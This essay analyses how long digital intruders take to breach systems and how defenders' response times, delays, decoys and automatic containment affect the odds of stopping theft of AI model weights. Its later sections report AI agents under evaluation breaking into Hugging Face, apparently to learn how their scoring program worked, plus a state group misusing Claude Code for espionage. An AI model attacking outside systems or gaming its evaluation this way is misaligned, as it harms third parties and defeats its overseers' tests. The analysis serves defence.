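In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers have little success while learning about the system, much more during a phase of standard attacks, and little again when they have to innovate. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. McQueen and colleagues later took from Jonsson's experiments an average of about four hours for a team of two nonprofessional attackers to compromise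 a system.

Combining the two findings gives a rough idea of the delay. If T is the working time until the next breach, the chance that it exceeds t hours is

P(T > t) = e^(−t/4)

This distribution has no minimum time, and the breach comes within the first minute about one time in 240. If responders need an hour after the alarm, and the attackers work without a break, the responders' chance of arriving before the breach is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. For a steel door with the same four-hour average and a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the same responders would almost certainly arrive in time if the alarm went off at the first blow.

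An exponential distribution is also memoryless, so attackers who have failed for three hours still need another four on average, whereas a drill that has run for three hours leaves a thinner door. A late alarm would be as useful as an early one, provided it came before the breach. This is more favorable to the defender than the ten-second exploit because the students did at least part of their searching on the target itself. Attackers who had practiced on a copy could have skipped much of that work.

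Observations of real attacks have a different problem, because the times they record can include the wait for an attacker. The Honeynet Project set up decoy computers so its members could watch hackers at work. Route Fifty's *Hackers make a beeline* (2001) reports that the fastest attack came within 15 minutes, and that the shortest average life span was 72 hours, for a server running Red Hat Linux 6.2. Both figures include that wait, so they don't show how long it took to break into the server once somebody started trying.

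The most influential model of time to compromise came from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues designed it for industrial control systems and distinguished three situations in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005). An attacker with a ready exploit for a known flaw needs one working day on average. An attacker without one needs about 5.8 days for each attempt to find or write an exploit. If no known flaw is usable, the attacker has to find a new one or wait for somebody else to do so. The researchers assumed that new flaws appear every 30.42 days on average.

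The chance of having a ready exploit is P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of known flaws in all products, which was 9,447. The expected time in days is

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times for the three situations, and u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the component's known flaws.

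For an expert with 450 exploits attacking a component with 19 known flaws, P₁ is about 0.60, and u is zero because an expert in the model can exploit every known flaw. The expected time is therefore 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. If the component has no known flaws, the expert waits half an interval, about 15.2 days, for a new one and then spends 5.8 days on the exploit, for a total of 21 days.

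McQueen and colleagues applied the formula to a small control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade reduced the number of serious flaws found by a scanning program from 154 to 21, but the number of known flaws in the weakest component fell only from 19 to 11. The table gives the expected days to compromise that component before and after the upgrade, and in a hypothetical case where it has no known flaws.

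| Attacker | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The upgrade delays an expert attacker by less than an extra day. McQueen and colleagues report that the delay increases by 13 to 30 percent depending on the attacker's skill, but their figures for a novice give an increase of about 43 percent.

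The inputs are far too uncertain to justify the decimals. The researchers chose one working day for using a ready exploit "somewhat arbitrarily", and had an expert judge a sample of 20 flaws to estimate what attackers at each skill level could exploit. They say they had not validated the results. Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, count the measure among the most successful in cybersecurity, but find mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

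Even with perfect inputs, these estimates in days would not measure delay after an alarm, because nearly all of the expert's 21 days go into waiting for a flaw and preparing an exploit, which need not involve the target. A companion paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small Scada Control System*, has the same problem. It represents an attack as a graph with an expected time to compromise on each link. Adding up those times gives an estimate of the attacker's total effort, not of the time left when a sensor goes off, even though the graph looks much like a physical path diagram.

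Such estimates are better suited to comparing designs. Leversage and Byres (2008) use theirs this way in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*. They divide a network into zones, adapt a biological model of predators to describe the attacker, and calculate time ranges that managers can use to decide where to spend money.

Physical delay figures are also imperfect. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues at Sandia acknowledge in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013) that measured data are often sparse. But testers can improve the estimate by attacking another door of the same design. When software testers find a flaw, the maker normally fixes it, so the time they took to find it applies to a version that careful customers no longer use. The flaws they missed remain, and the test gives little idea of how long someone else will need to find them.

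### Firewalls in a physical path model

Engineers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory put software barriers into a physical timing model. MacDonald, Clements and colleagues describe the prototype, called the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT), in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*. It represents rooms and network zones as points on one map. The connections between points have safeguards, and each safeguard has a delay and a probability of detection. The tool simulates an adversary trying many routes and compares the time the adversary still needs after the first detection with the time the responders need.

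The first target was a switch in an electrical substation, which an attacker could open by hand or through a computer. The combined map can show routes that separate physical and computer assessments would miss. For instance, an attacker who takes over an access control server can unlock password-controlled doors throughout the site. The engineers also found that one system was more secure than its operators had claimed, because its alarms were separate from its access controls.

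The weak point is the numbers for software. The engineers' table of "notional" values gives a firewall, a two-factor login and a network access control program the same figures. Each has a detection probability of 0.25, a delay of 3 for a stealthy attacker and a delay of 6 for one in a hurry. Oddly, the hurried attacker takes twice as long, and the paper doesn't explain why. The engineers acknowledge that delay and detection data for cyber safeguards are not widely available, and they list testing as future work.

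The probability of interruption can depend heavily on those numbers. Suppose an attacker has to pass all three software safeguards, each of which takes three minutes and has a 0.25 chance of raising an alarm at the start. Responders need five minutes. Alarms at the first two safeguards leave them nine and six minutes, which is enough time, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. If the attacker has an instant exploit for the second safeguard, only an alarm at the first leaves enough time, and the probability falls to 0.25. With instant exploits for any two, it falls to zero. The map of possible routes is still useful, but a single probability of interruption calculated from it is only as reliable as the guess that the attacker has no exploit.

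### Delay that skill does not shorten

A defender can avoid estimating how long a software barrier will hold by adding a wait of known length. This imposed delay is a minimum time set by a clock, an approval or a channel's capacity, and the attacker's skill does not shorten it while the limit holds. For example, if a login accepts only ten guesses a minute, trying all 456,976 possibilities for the four-letter password takes about 32 days, however fast the attacker's computer is. But if the attacker steals the system's file of scrambled passwords, they can test guesses on their own machine, and the 32 days may shrink to half a second.

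Bank vaults have long used time locks that keep the door shut until a set hour, even if a robber forces the manager to enter the combination. Some cryptocurrency systems have a similar timelock, which holds a withdrawal for, say, two days so that the owners can cancel it. An AI developer could require a 24-hour wait between a request to export model weights and the export. In each case the wait helps only if somebody notices the request and can stop it.

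The wait also has to be longer than the slowest realistic response. A 24-hour wait is much longer than Schwartau's exposure time of nine minutes and ten seconds, but shorter than the 64 hours he says notification can take, so a thief who made the request on a Friday evening might have the file before anyone read the alert. The developer would need a wait of about three days, or staff on duty at weekends.

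The delay from two-person approval is less predictable. Smith describes a safe for Titan II nuclear missile launch codes that had two padlocks, so that neither member of the launch crew could open it alone. Two willing officers, however, could open it immediately. Similarly, a second approver for a file export may take an hour to reply, or may click "approve" in five seconds without reading the request. An intruder who controls both accounts does not have to wait for anyone. Approval gives a second person a chance to notice the theft, but guaranteeing a minimum delay also requires a timer.

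A waiting period delays only intruders who can't bypass it. If it is a setting on the server that holds the weights, an intruder who controls that server can switch it off or change the clock. A separate machine should therefore enforce the wait, and every way of getting the file out, including backups, has to pass through that machine. If one intruder in 20 can bypass the wait, the probability of interruption can't exceed 0.95, however long the wait is.

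A program that only holds requests for a fixed time could also have an undiscovered flaw, but it can be much smaller than a firewall that has to interpret all kinds of traffic, and a simpler design is easier to test. Legitimate users have to wait too. That may be acceptable for a rare export of the weights, but not for the servers that read them all day to answer customers. For those servers, it is more practical to limit the capacity of the connection to the outside, since a thief has to send a very large file through it.

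### Decoys as a source of delay

Defenders can also waste an intruder's time with decoys, such as fake servers or files that no legitimate user has any reason to open. A realistic decoy can raise an alarm when the intruder touches it and delay them while they examine it. Schwartau suggests diverting a hacker into a decoy after detection, so that the defender can watch and trace them. McQueen and colleagues propose software that feeds false results to an attacker's scanning tools, which would lead the attacker to try exploits that fail and set off alarms. Their case study does not test this strategy.

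Suppose an intruder faces ten servers that look alike, only one of which holds the model weights. The intruder searches them in random order and spends ten minutes on each decoy, while responders need 25 minutes from the first alarm. The intruder has a 90% chance of hitting at least one decoy before the real server. The responders have enough time only if the intruder hits at least three, and the chance of that is 70%. The decoys therefore raise the chance of stopping the intruder before they reach the weights from zero to 70%, without making the real server any harder to break into.

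The benefit disappears if the intruder can recognize the decoys or already knows which server to attack. It also depends on how quickly the intruder works. An automated attack that checks each server in five seconds would still trigger an alarm nine times in ten, but it would reach the real server within 45 seconds of that alarm, when the responders would still need more than 24 minutes.

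## Attacks that run faster than people can respond

An alarm that leaves 45 seconds to respond is no help if the response begins with a phone call. Guards and burglars move at roughly the same speed, because both have to walk, drive and open doors. In a computer network, the intruder can automate most of the work, while the defender may still be waiting for a person to read a message and decide what to do.

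### Alarm, triage, decision and containment

A network defender's response has four parts. First, the alarm reaches whoever will deal with it. That person then triages it, which means checking whether it is genuine and how serious it is, as a guard checks a camera after a fence sensor trips. Next, someone with authority decides what to do. The last part is containment, such as disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen login, which corresponds to the guards' arrival. Containment can be very quick because nobody has to travel. Triage and the decision take longer when people do them, especially at night.

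The following example uses invented numbers. An intruder wants to copy a file from a company's server and has to pass through two other machines to get there. Each machine has a sensor that may raise an alarm when the intruder arrives.

| Machine | Chance of an alarm | Attack time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.3 | 60 min |
| Second machine | 0.5 | 30 min |
| Server with the file | 0.6 | 12 min |

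An alarm takes one minute to reach an analyst, who spends 15 minutes on triage and another 20 minutes getting a manager's permission to disconnect the machine. Disconnecting it takes four minutes, so the response time is 40 minutes. Only an alarm on the first machine comes early enough, so the probability of interruption is 0.3.

The company could let analysts disconnect machines without asking. This cuts the response time to 20 minutes, which makes the second alarm timely too and raises the probability to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Or it could let a program disconnect the machine within two minutes of any alarm. All three alarms are then timely, and the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.86. In both cases, the manager decides before the attack, by writing a rule, so the decision no longer delays the response.

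Now suppose the attack runs ten times as fast, so that the three alarms leave six minutes, three minutes and 72 seconds.

| Response | Response time | Probability of interruption, original attack | Probability of interruption, attack ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves | 40 min | 0.30 | 0 |
| Analyst acts alone | 20 min | 0.65 | 0 |
| Automatic isolation | 2 min | 0.86 | 0.65 |
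| Automatic isolation, ten times as fast | 12 s | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Against the faster attack, perfect sensors would not help either of the human responses, because even the earliest alarm leaves only six minutes.

### What happens when everything speeds up

The last row of the table shows that a faster attack doesn't necessarily favor the attacker. Suppose every time in the calculation shrinks by the same factor c. The attack time left after an alarm becomes c·tₐ and the response time becomes c·tᵣ, so the defender is in time if

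c·tₐ − c·tᵣ > 0

Because c is positive, this is true exactly when tₐ is greater than tᵣ. The same alarms are therefore timely, and the probability of interruption doesn't change. EASI's bell curve gives the same answer, since the mean margin μ and the standard deviation σ both shrink by the factor c and the formula depends only on μ/σ.

This assumes that the sensors catch a fast intruder as often as a slow one, which may be wrong in either direction. A program that checks for odd behavior every five minutes could miss an attack that lasts four minutes, but a sudden burst of activity may be easier to notice than the same activity spread over a week.

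The result changes if part of the response can't shrink. Let m be the part of the response that machines do and h the part that people do. The defender is then in time only if

c·tₐ > c·m + h, or c > h/(tₐ − m)

With the manager's approval, people take 35 of the 40 minutes and machines take five. The first alarm leaves 60 minutes, so it comes in time only if c is greater than 35/55, or about 0.64. An attack only 1.6 times as fast as the original therefore makes every alarm too late.

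An attacker may also have to wait for people. If tₐ now covers only the automated part of the remaining attack, and the attacker's human decisions take a further time g, the condition becomes c·tₐ + g > c·m + h. As the machines on both sides get faster, c approaches zero and the condition reduces to g > h. Speed breaks the timing model when only one side has a human step, or when one side's human step is much longer. An imposed delay works like g, since a clock or a channel of limited capacity doesn't speed up with the attacker's software.

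An attacker's people can choose the target, study it and approve the plan before the first sensor trips, so the time they take doesn't give the defender longer to respond. The attacker therefore has some advantage, because the defender's people usually start work only once the sensor has tripped.

### Timings from real intrusions

Three companies that investigate break-ins publish timings every year. All three also sell security products or services and benefit if customers worry about fast attacks, which is a reason to check what each one measured.

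CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, an interval the company calls breakout time. It describes this as a 65 percent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave within four minutes of first access. These extremes are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't include the number of cases, and a company that watches more intrusions will see faster extremes even if the typical intruder hasn't changed.

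In some intrusions, one criminal group gets in and a second carries out the theft or extortion. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, puts the median time for this hand-off, from the first group's access to the second's, at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Only 9 percent of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved this division of labor.

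The hand-off time fell from eight hours to 22 seconds without attackers having to work that much faster. The first group used to advertise its access and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's software during the original break-in, so the second group has access before any of its members has looked at the network. In one case, Mandiant found about 70 minutes between the infection and the hand-off, and another 45 before the second group began working by hand. That group went on to steal terabytes of data. An analyst who cleaned up the first machine within an hour and a half of the infection would still have been in time to prevent the theft, even though the hand-off had already taken place.

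Time to exfiltration, measured from the initial compromise to confirmed data theft, comes closest to what the owner of model weights would want to know. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents that the company's investigators handled in 2025. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. The median was two days. Exfiltration took less than an hour in 22 percent of all the intrusions, although the company's announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), presents 72 minutes as the time needed in the fastest cases.

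| Publisher | What the interval covers | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to a second system | Average 29 min | About 48 min in 2024 |
| Mandiant | First group's access to second group's access | Median 22 s | Over 8 h in 2022 |
| Palo Alto Networks | First compromise to confirmed data theft | Fastest quarter within 72 min; median 2 days | Fastest quarter within 285 min in 2024 |

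These intervals all start at first access, but the timing rule uses the time left after the first alarm, which is shorter unless the alarm goes off at once. If an alarm went off at the moment of every entry and the defender always needed an hour to respond, the probability of interruption would be about 0.78 using Palo Alto Networks' figures, because 22 percent of the intruders would already have taken something. Even a defender who needs an hour would therefore usually have enough time when the alarm is early. If the entry alarm worked only half the time and nothing later raised a timely alarm, the probability would fall to 0.39.

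The sample isn't representative either. In all of Palo Alto Networks' cases, the victim's security team had called for help, so the sample leaves out intrusions that a team stopped by itself within minutes, which makes defenders look worse than they are. It also leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed, which probably makes defenders look better than they are.

Measured containment times are harder to find than measured attack times. Mandiant describes a company that suffered two intrusions. The first ended in stolen customer data and ransomware. While Mandiant was helping the company regain control, another group got in through an unrelated infected download, moved between machines and created new accounts. The defenders removed this group within two hours of the break-in, which Mandiant attributes to their heightened vigilance after the first attack. Those two hours include the time before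 anyone noticed, so the response itself was shorter. Still, a quarter of the intruders in Palo Alto Networks' data reached exfiltration within 72 minutes, and this team took longer than that even though it was already on alert.

If intruders become four times as fast, a defender has to respond four times as fast to keep the same probability of interruption. In the invented example, the response would have to take 10 minutes instead of 40, but the manager's decision alone takes 20.

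The companies disagree about why attacks are speeding up. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike attribute much of the speedup to AI. Kutscher (2026), writing in *M-Trends 2026* as head of Mandiant's consulting business, doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. The cause can't be determined from the timings alone, since a stolen password or a better arrangement between criminal groups can also save attackers hours. Palo Alto Networks itself found that preventable security gaps had contributed to more than 90 percent of its incidents.

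### AI systems as intruders

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of intruders who had misused its software. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, a trade-press summary, the intruders targeted about 30 organizations and used Claude Code, a programming tool, for 80 to 90 percent of the work.

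People still made decisions at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, according to an Anthropic estimate quoted in Breached.company's *Anthropic exposes first AI orchestrated cyber espionage*. The intruders also had to check critical steps by hand because the model's output included made-up results, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*.

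If those percentages were shares of time, and the AI did its part instantly, the whole attack could run at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as fast as before, because people would still have to do the rest. They are shares of the work, so this is only a rough guide. But the intruders evidently still had to wait for one of their own people to make some decisions, and a defender who noticed them just before one of those decisions would have had longer to respond than the speed of the software suggests.

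Sources disagree about that speed. SecureWorld reports thousands of requests to the model, sometimes several per second, while Breached.company and The AI Track report thousands per second. The lower rate is easier to believe for a campaign against 30 organizations. Neither rate measures how long an attack took, because an intruder can send many requests that don't advance the attack.

Controlled tests give a clearer idea of what AI systems can do without help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview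 was the first model to finish. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) also quotes AISI's result for a second network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts and no earlier model had completed. Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions had the same chance of finishing The Last Ones, close to one half, they would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer version is really better.

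The 20 hours measure human effort, not the model's running time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces an AISI chart that plots steps completed against the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The running time depends on how fast the model processes those tokens. A model that has to write a million tokens would take about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second, but only 33 minutes at 500. The same score could therefore come from an attack that gives a security team most of a working day to respond or from one that ends before the team has reached the manager.

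More importantly for the timing model, AISI notes that the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the tests did not penalize the AI model for actions that would have set off alarms. The tests therefore measure whether a model can finish when the probability of detection is zero. A model with no incentive to avoid detection may be much easier to detect than a careful human intruder, and one that has to avoid detection may be slower. AISI draws no conclusion about well-defended networks, and by May it was building tests with active defenses.

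### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' computer security skills. An agent is an AI model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as running programs. OpenAI (2026) published the dates in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
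|---|---|---|
| 11 | Attack begins | 0 |
| 13 | Attack ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face, having detected the attack by then, discloses it | 5 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely attackers and moves to contain them | 9 |

The incident was not a theft of model weights. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and concluded in August that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

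The attack lasted about two days, which is long enough for people to respond if they know about it. Finding out who was responsible took longer. OpenAI was running the agents and was in the best position to stop them at the source, but it didn't connect them to the attack until a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face could protect its own machines without knowing who the attacker was, so attribution isn't always part of the response time, but it is when the only effective response is to switch off the attacking system.

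METR also found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined the attack. A large number of agents can overwhelm human responders even if no single agent is fast. Suppose 700 agents set off one alarm each, triage takes 15 minutes per alarm, and ten analysts share the work. They would need 17.5 hours to get through the queue, and the most important alarm may be near the end. In the timing formula, response time doesn't depend on what the attacker does, but here the attacker can lengthen it by setting off more alarms.

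### Automatic containment and false alarms

Defenders can respond to faster attackers by automating too. Palo Alto Networks blames slow containment on unclear responsibility and on manual checks that can't keep up, and it recommends giving software explicit authority to isolate machines and cancel logins. The company sells such software, but the scaling argument supports its recommendation, because a defender who removes the human step can keep pace with an attacker who has done the same.

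Hehl (2026), in *What Mandiant M-Trends 2026's 22-Second Hand-Off Means for Your SOC*, proposes automating only the triage. Software would gather the evidence, and a named person would approve every isolation. Hehl works for Foresite, which sells this arrangement. He argues that no human can decide within 22 seconds, but that nobody has to, because the second group usually starts work later. He says a well-run team can use the 70 and 45 minutes in Mandiant's case.

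He is right about that case. In the invented example, reducing triage from 15 minutes to almost nothing would cut the response time to about 25 minutes and raise the probability of interruption to 0.65. Against the attack that runs ten times as fast, the probability would still be zero, because the manager takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the whole attack.

The case for keeping a person involved rests on false alarms. Hehl cites research by Google that puts the false-positive rate at 83 percent, meaning that about five in six of the alerts that analysts process turn out to be harmless. A program that isolated a machine after each of them would mostly be disconnecting colleagues and customers. Whether this is worth it depends on the costs. Let a be the number of serious attacks expected per year, ΔP the increase in the probability of interruption, L the loss from a successful attack,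 f the number of false alarms per year and C the cost of each unnecessary shutdown. Automatic isolation pays if

a × ΔP × L > f × C

Suppose the company in the example expects one serious attack in ten years and would lose $1 billion if it succeeded. Replacing the manager with automatic isolation raises the probability of interruption from 0.30 to 0.86, which reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.56 × $1 billion = $56 million a year. If there are 1,000 false alarms a year and each shutdown costs $100,000, the shutdowns cost $100 million a year, and the company would do better to keep the manager.

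It could instead let the program act only on the alarms it is surest about and send the others to people. Suppose this reduces automatic false shutdowns to 50 a year, but only half of the genuine alarms are clear enough for the program to act on. People still have time to deal with the other half at the first machine. They do not at the second machine and the server, so only the clear alarms count there, and the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.63. The improvement over human approval alone is worth about $33 million a year, and the false shutdowns cost $5 million. Against the attack that runs ten times as fast, the probability of interruption is 0.36 with this arrangement and zero with human approval alone.

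The company can also block large outgoing transfers from the server that holds a model's weights. This form of containment does much less damage than switching the server off, because customers can still get answers from the model while someone investigates.

Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. A rival who wants to disrupt the service, not steal the weights, could set off alarms so that the containment program interrupts the service. A thief could do the same for several weeks until the staff lose confidence in the program and turn it off, which would return the response time to 40 minutes.

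## Remote adversaries whom no guard can intercept

A program that isolates a machine two minutes after an alarm may save the file, but unlike an arrested burglar, the intruder can try again the same afternoon, possibly from another country. The timing calculation omits this difference because it covers only one attempt at a time.

### What guards achieve by catching an intruder

Guards who catch a thief end the attempt, take back anything stolen, seize the tools, and hold the thief, who then can't try again. Police can then try to find out who sent the thief, and news of the arrest may discourage others. According to the IAEA, potential attackers leave a site alone if they think their chance of success is too low or the risk to themselves too high, and an arrest gives them more reason to think both.

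Not every interruption ends this well. Burglars who hear a siren may run away, which still counts as neutralization under the physical method. But they were within reach of the guards, and they take that risk again on every later visit.

### What digital containment achieves

Ending a session cuts an open connection, but an intruder with a working password can log in again within seconds. Isolating a machine removes the intruder's access to it, but not to other machines they have already reached. Revoking credentials disables a stolen password or access token, so the intruder has to steal another or find a different way in. Disconnecting the whole network stops every intruder who depends on that connection, but only for as long as the company can do without it.

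| Response | Ends the attempt | Holds the person | Takes tools away | Deters others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards capture the intruder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through low odds and personal risk |
| Ending a session | Until the next login | No | No | Hardly |
| Isolating a machine | On that machine | No | Software left on it | Through low odds |
| Revoking credentials | If the intruder has no other way in | No | The stolen login | Through low odds |
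| Disconnecting the network | While it lasts | No | No | Hardly |

A digital response can hurt an attacker more than an arrest would if it makes the attacker's exploit useless. An exploit may have taken months to develop, whereas a burglar can cheaply replace a confiscated drill. If the defender identifies the flaw the intruder used and the software's maker fixes it, the exploit stops working against every customer who installs the fix. An intruder who used a stolen password loses much less.

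The personal risk is harder to replace. Let s be the attacker's chance of success, V the value of success to them, c the cost of an attempt, q the chance of capture and F the harm that capture would do them. An attempt is worthwhile if

sV > c + qF

Containment lowers the attacker's chance of success, s, and may raise the cost of an attempt, c. The chance of punishment, q, is close to zero for attackers who stay in a country that won't extradite them, so even a very long prison sentence hardly affects their decision. If s is 0.05 and the model weights are worth $1 billion to the attacker, any attempt that costs less than $50 million is worthwhile.

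### Twenty attempts

Suppose a network stops 95 percent of attempts, the attacker makes 20, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

To keep the risk over all 20 attempts to 5 percent, the defender would have to stop about 99.74 percent of them, missing one attempt in 390 instead of one in 20.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, describes the protection that AI developers would need against the most capable states. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state with that full budget could afford 20 serious attempts at $50 million each.

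Capture changes the result even if it is fairly rare. Let p be the probability of interruption and k the chance that an interruption also ends the campaign, for example because the guards catch the whole team. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying until they succeed, the chance that they eventually do is

S = (1 − p) / [1 − p(1 − k)]

With p at 0.95 and k at zero, S is 1, so the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. S falls to 0.34 if one interruption in ten ends the campaign, and to about 0.10 if half do. A state can send a second team after losing the first, which makes k smaller than the chance of an arrest. But trained people willing to break into a guarded building are probably harder to replace than a stolen password.

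If the defender can't end the campaign, the next best thing is to slow it down. Suppose the weights are worth stealing for only a year, because better models will be available after that. An attacker who can try every week has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in that year. If each failure delays the next attempt by a month, the chance is 46 percent, and if the delay is three months, it is 19 percent. Ending a session may set the attacker back only a few seconds, so doing only that gains the defender very little, even if the alarm was timely.

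### Whether the attempts are independent

Defenders can learn from a failed attack by closing the route it took and watching for the same methods. Suppose the attacker's chance of success starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value after each failure. The attacker then has a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and only about a 40 percent chance even with unlimited attempts. If the chance per attempt stayed at 5 percent, the figure for 20 attempts would be 64 percent.

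Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If their chance of success instead rises by a tenth after each failure, they have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Automatic containment may help them learn, because if a connection drops seconds after a particular step, the attacker can infer that the step probably set off an alarm. The attacker can then change that step and try again, whereas a burglar who sets off an alarm may be arrested.

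Independence also fails if the 0.95 is an average of several possibilities. The defender's true probability of interruption might be 0.99 or 0.91, each equally likely. The average is still 0.95, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to 52 percent. In the extreme case, one attacker in 20 has a method that always works and the others have no chance, so the risk stays at 5 percent however often the attempt is repeated. The 64 percent is therefore too high if the same weakness decides every attempt, but it is too low if the attacker learns faster than the defender.

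Defenders can't easily learn from experience which of these is right, because a successful copy may leave no trace. A defender who has stopped 20 attempts and knows of no theft may have stopped every attempt, or may have missed the ones that succeeded. If the attempts stop, the attacker may have given up or may already have the file.

### Indictments, sanctions and seized servers

Governments have slower ways to act against people guards can't reach. An indictment names them and makes travel risky for them. Sanctions can freeze their assets and cut them off from banks. Seizing servers removes equipment they used to hide or control their attacks.

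In 2014 a US grand jury indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and none of them is known to have stood trial in the United States. Hackers can work without meeting anyone, so they can avoid the travel that sometimes leads to arrest. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, when he came to meet an employee of an American aircraft engine maker, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years.

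The evidence on deterrence is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by groups based in China had declined since mid-2014, soon after the indictment. FireEye also pointed to military reforms in China and public exposure of the groups, so the indictment's effect is unclear. Such operations also continued after the decline, if Anthropic is right about who misused its software in 2025.

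Attackers can undo seizures more directly. In December 2023 the FBI removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, was using to disguise its traffic. Restarting a router could make it vulnerable again, and security researchers saw the group trying to rebuild its network.

None of this interrupts a theft in progress, so it doesn't raise p, but it may reduce the number of attempts. If fear of exposure or the loss of servers cut the 20 attempts to 10, the chance of at least one success would fall from 64 to 40 percent. That reduction depends on measures that take months or years and on an adversary who cares about them. For example, a company that needs American customers has more to fear from sanctions than an intelligence service does.

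### An insider at Google

An insider can be arrested as well as disconnected, so insider theft should be an exception to the claim that nobody can intercept a digital thief. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, stole documents about its chips and AI data centers, not model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes how he copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022. The Wire China reports testimony that the copying removed the author names and folder details that Google's monitoring software relied on. That software was recording about six million uploads and downloads a day.

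Google noticed 66 of the uploaded files in early December 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads. An investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December, without realizing that he was in China raising money for his own company. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites the Justice Department as saying that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he signed the statement.

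A tip about Ding's company reached Google a few days later. According to The Wire China, Google suspended his access to its internal network within an hour. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, failed to log in, and began deleting thousands of PDF files from his work laptop. Google locked the laptop remotely about half an hour later. None of these measures could affect the copies in his personal account or keep him in the country.

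The FBI could intercept Ding. Google referred the case on 5 January 2024, and early the next morning officers broke down his door, searched the house and took his passport. He had a flight to Beijing the day after. Police formally arrested him in March.

The search came 595 days after the first uploads, far too late to interrupt the theft, but it may still have prevented harm. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anybody, or that he had opened them after uploading them. If he was the only holder, keeping him in California while police held his devices could have limited the documents' use. A late response is therefore worth more against an insider who hasn't yet passed on the copy than against a remote thief whose employer already has it.

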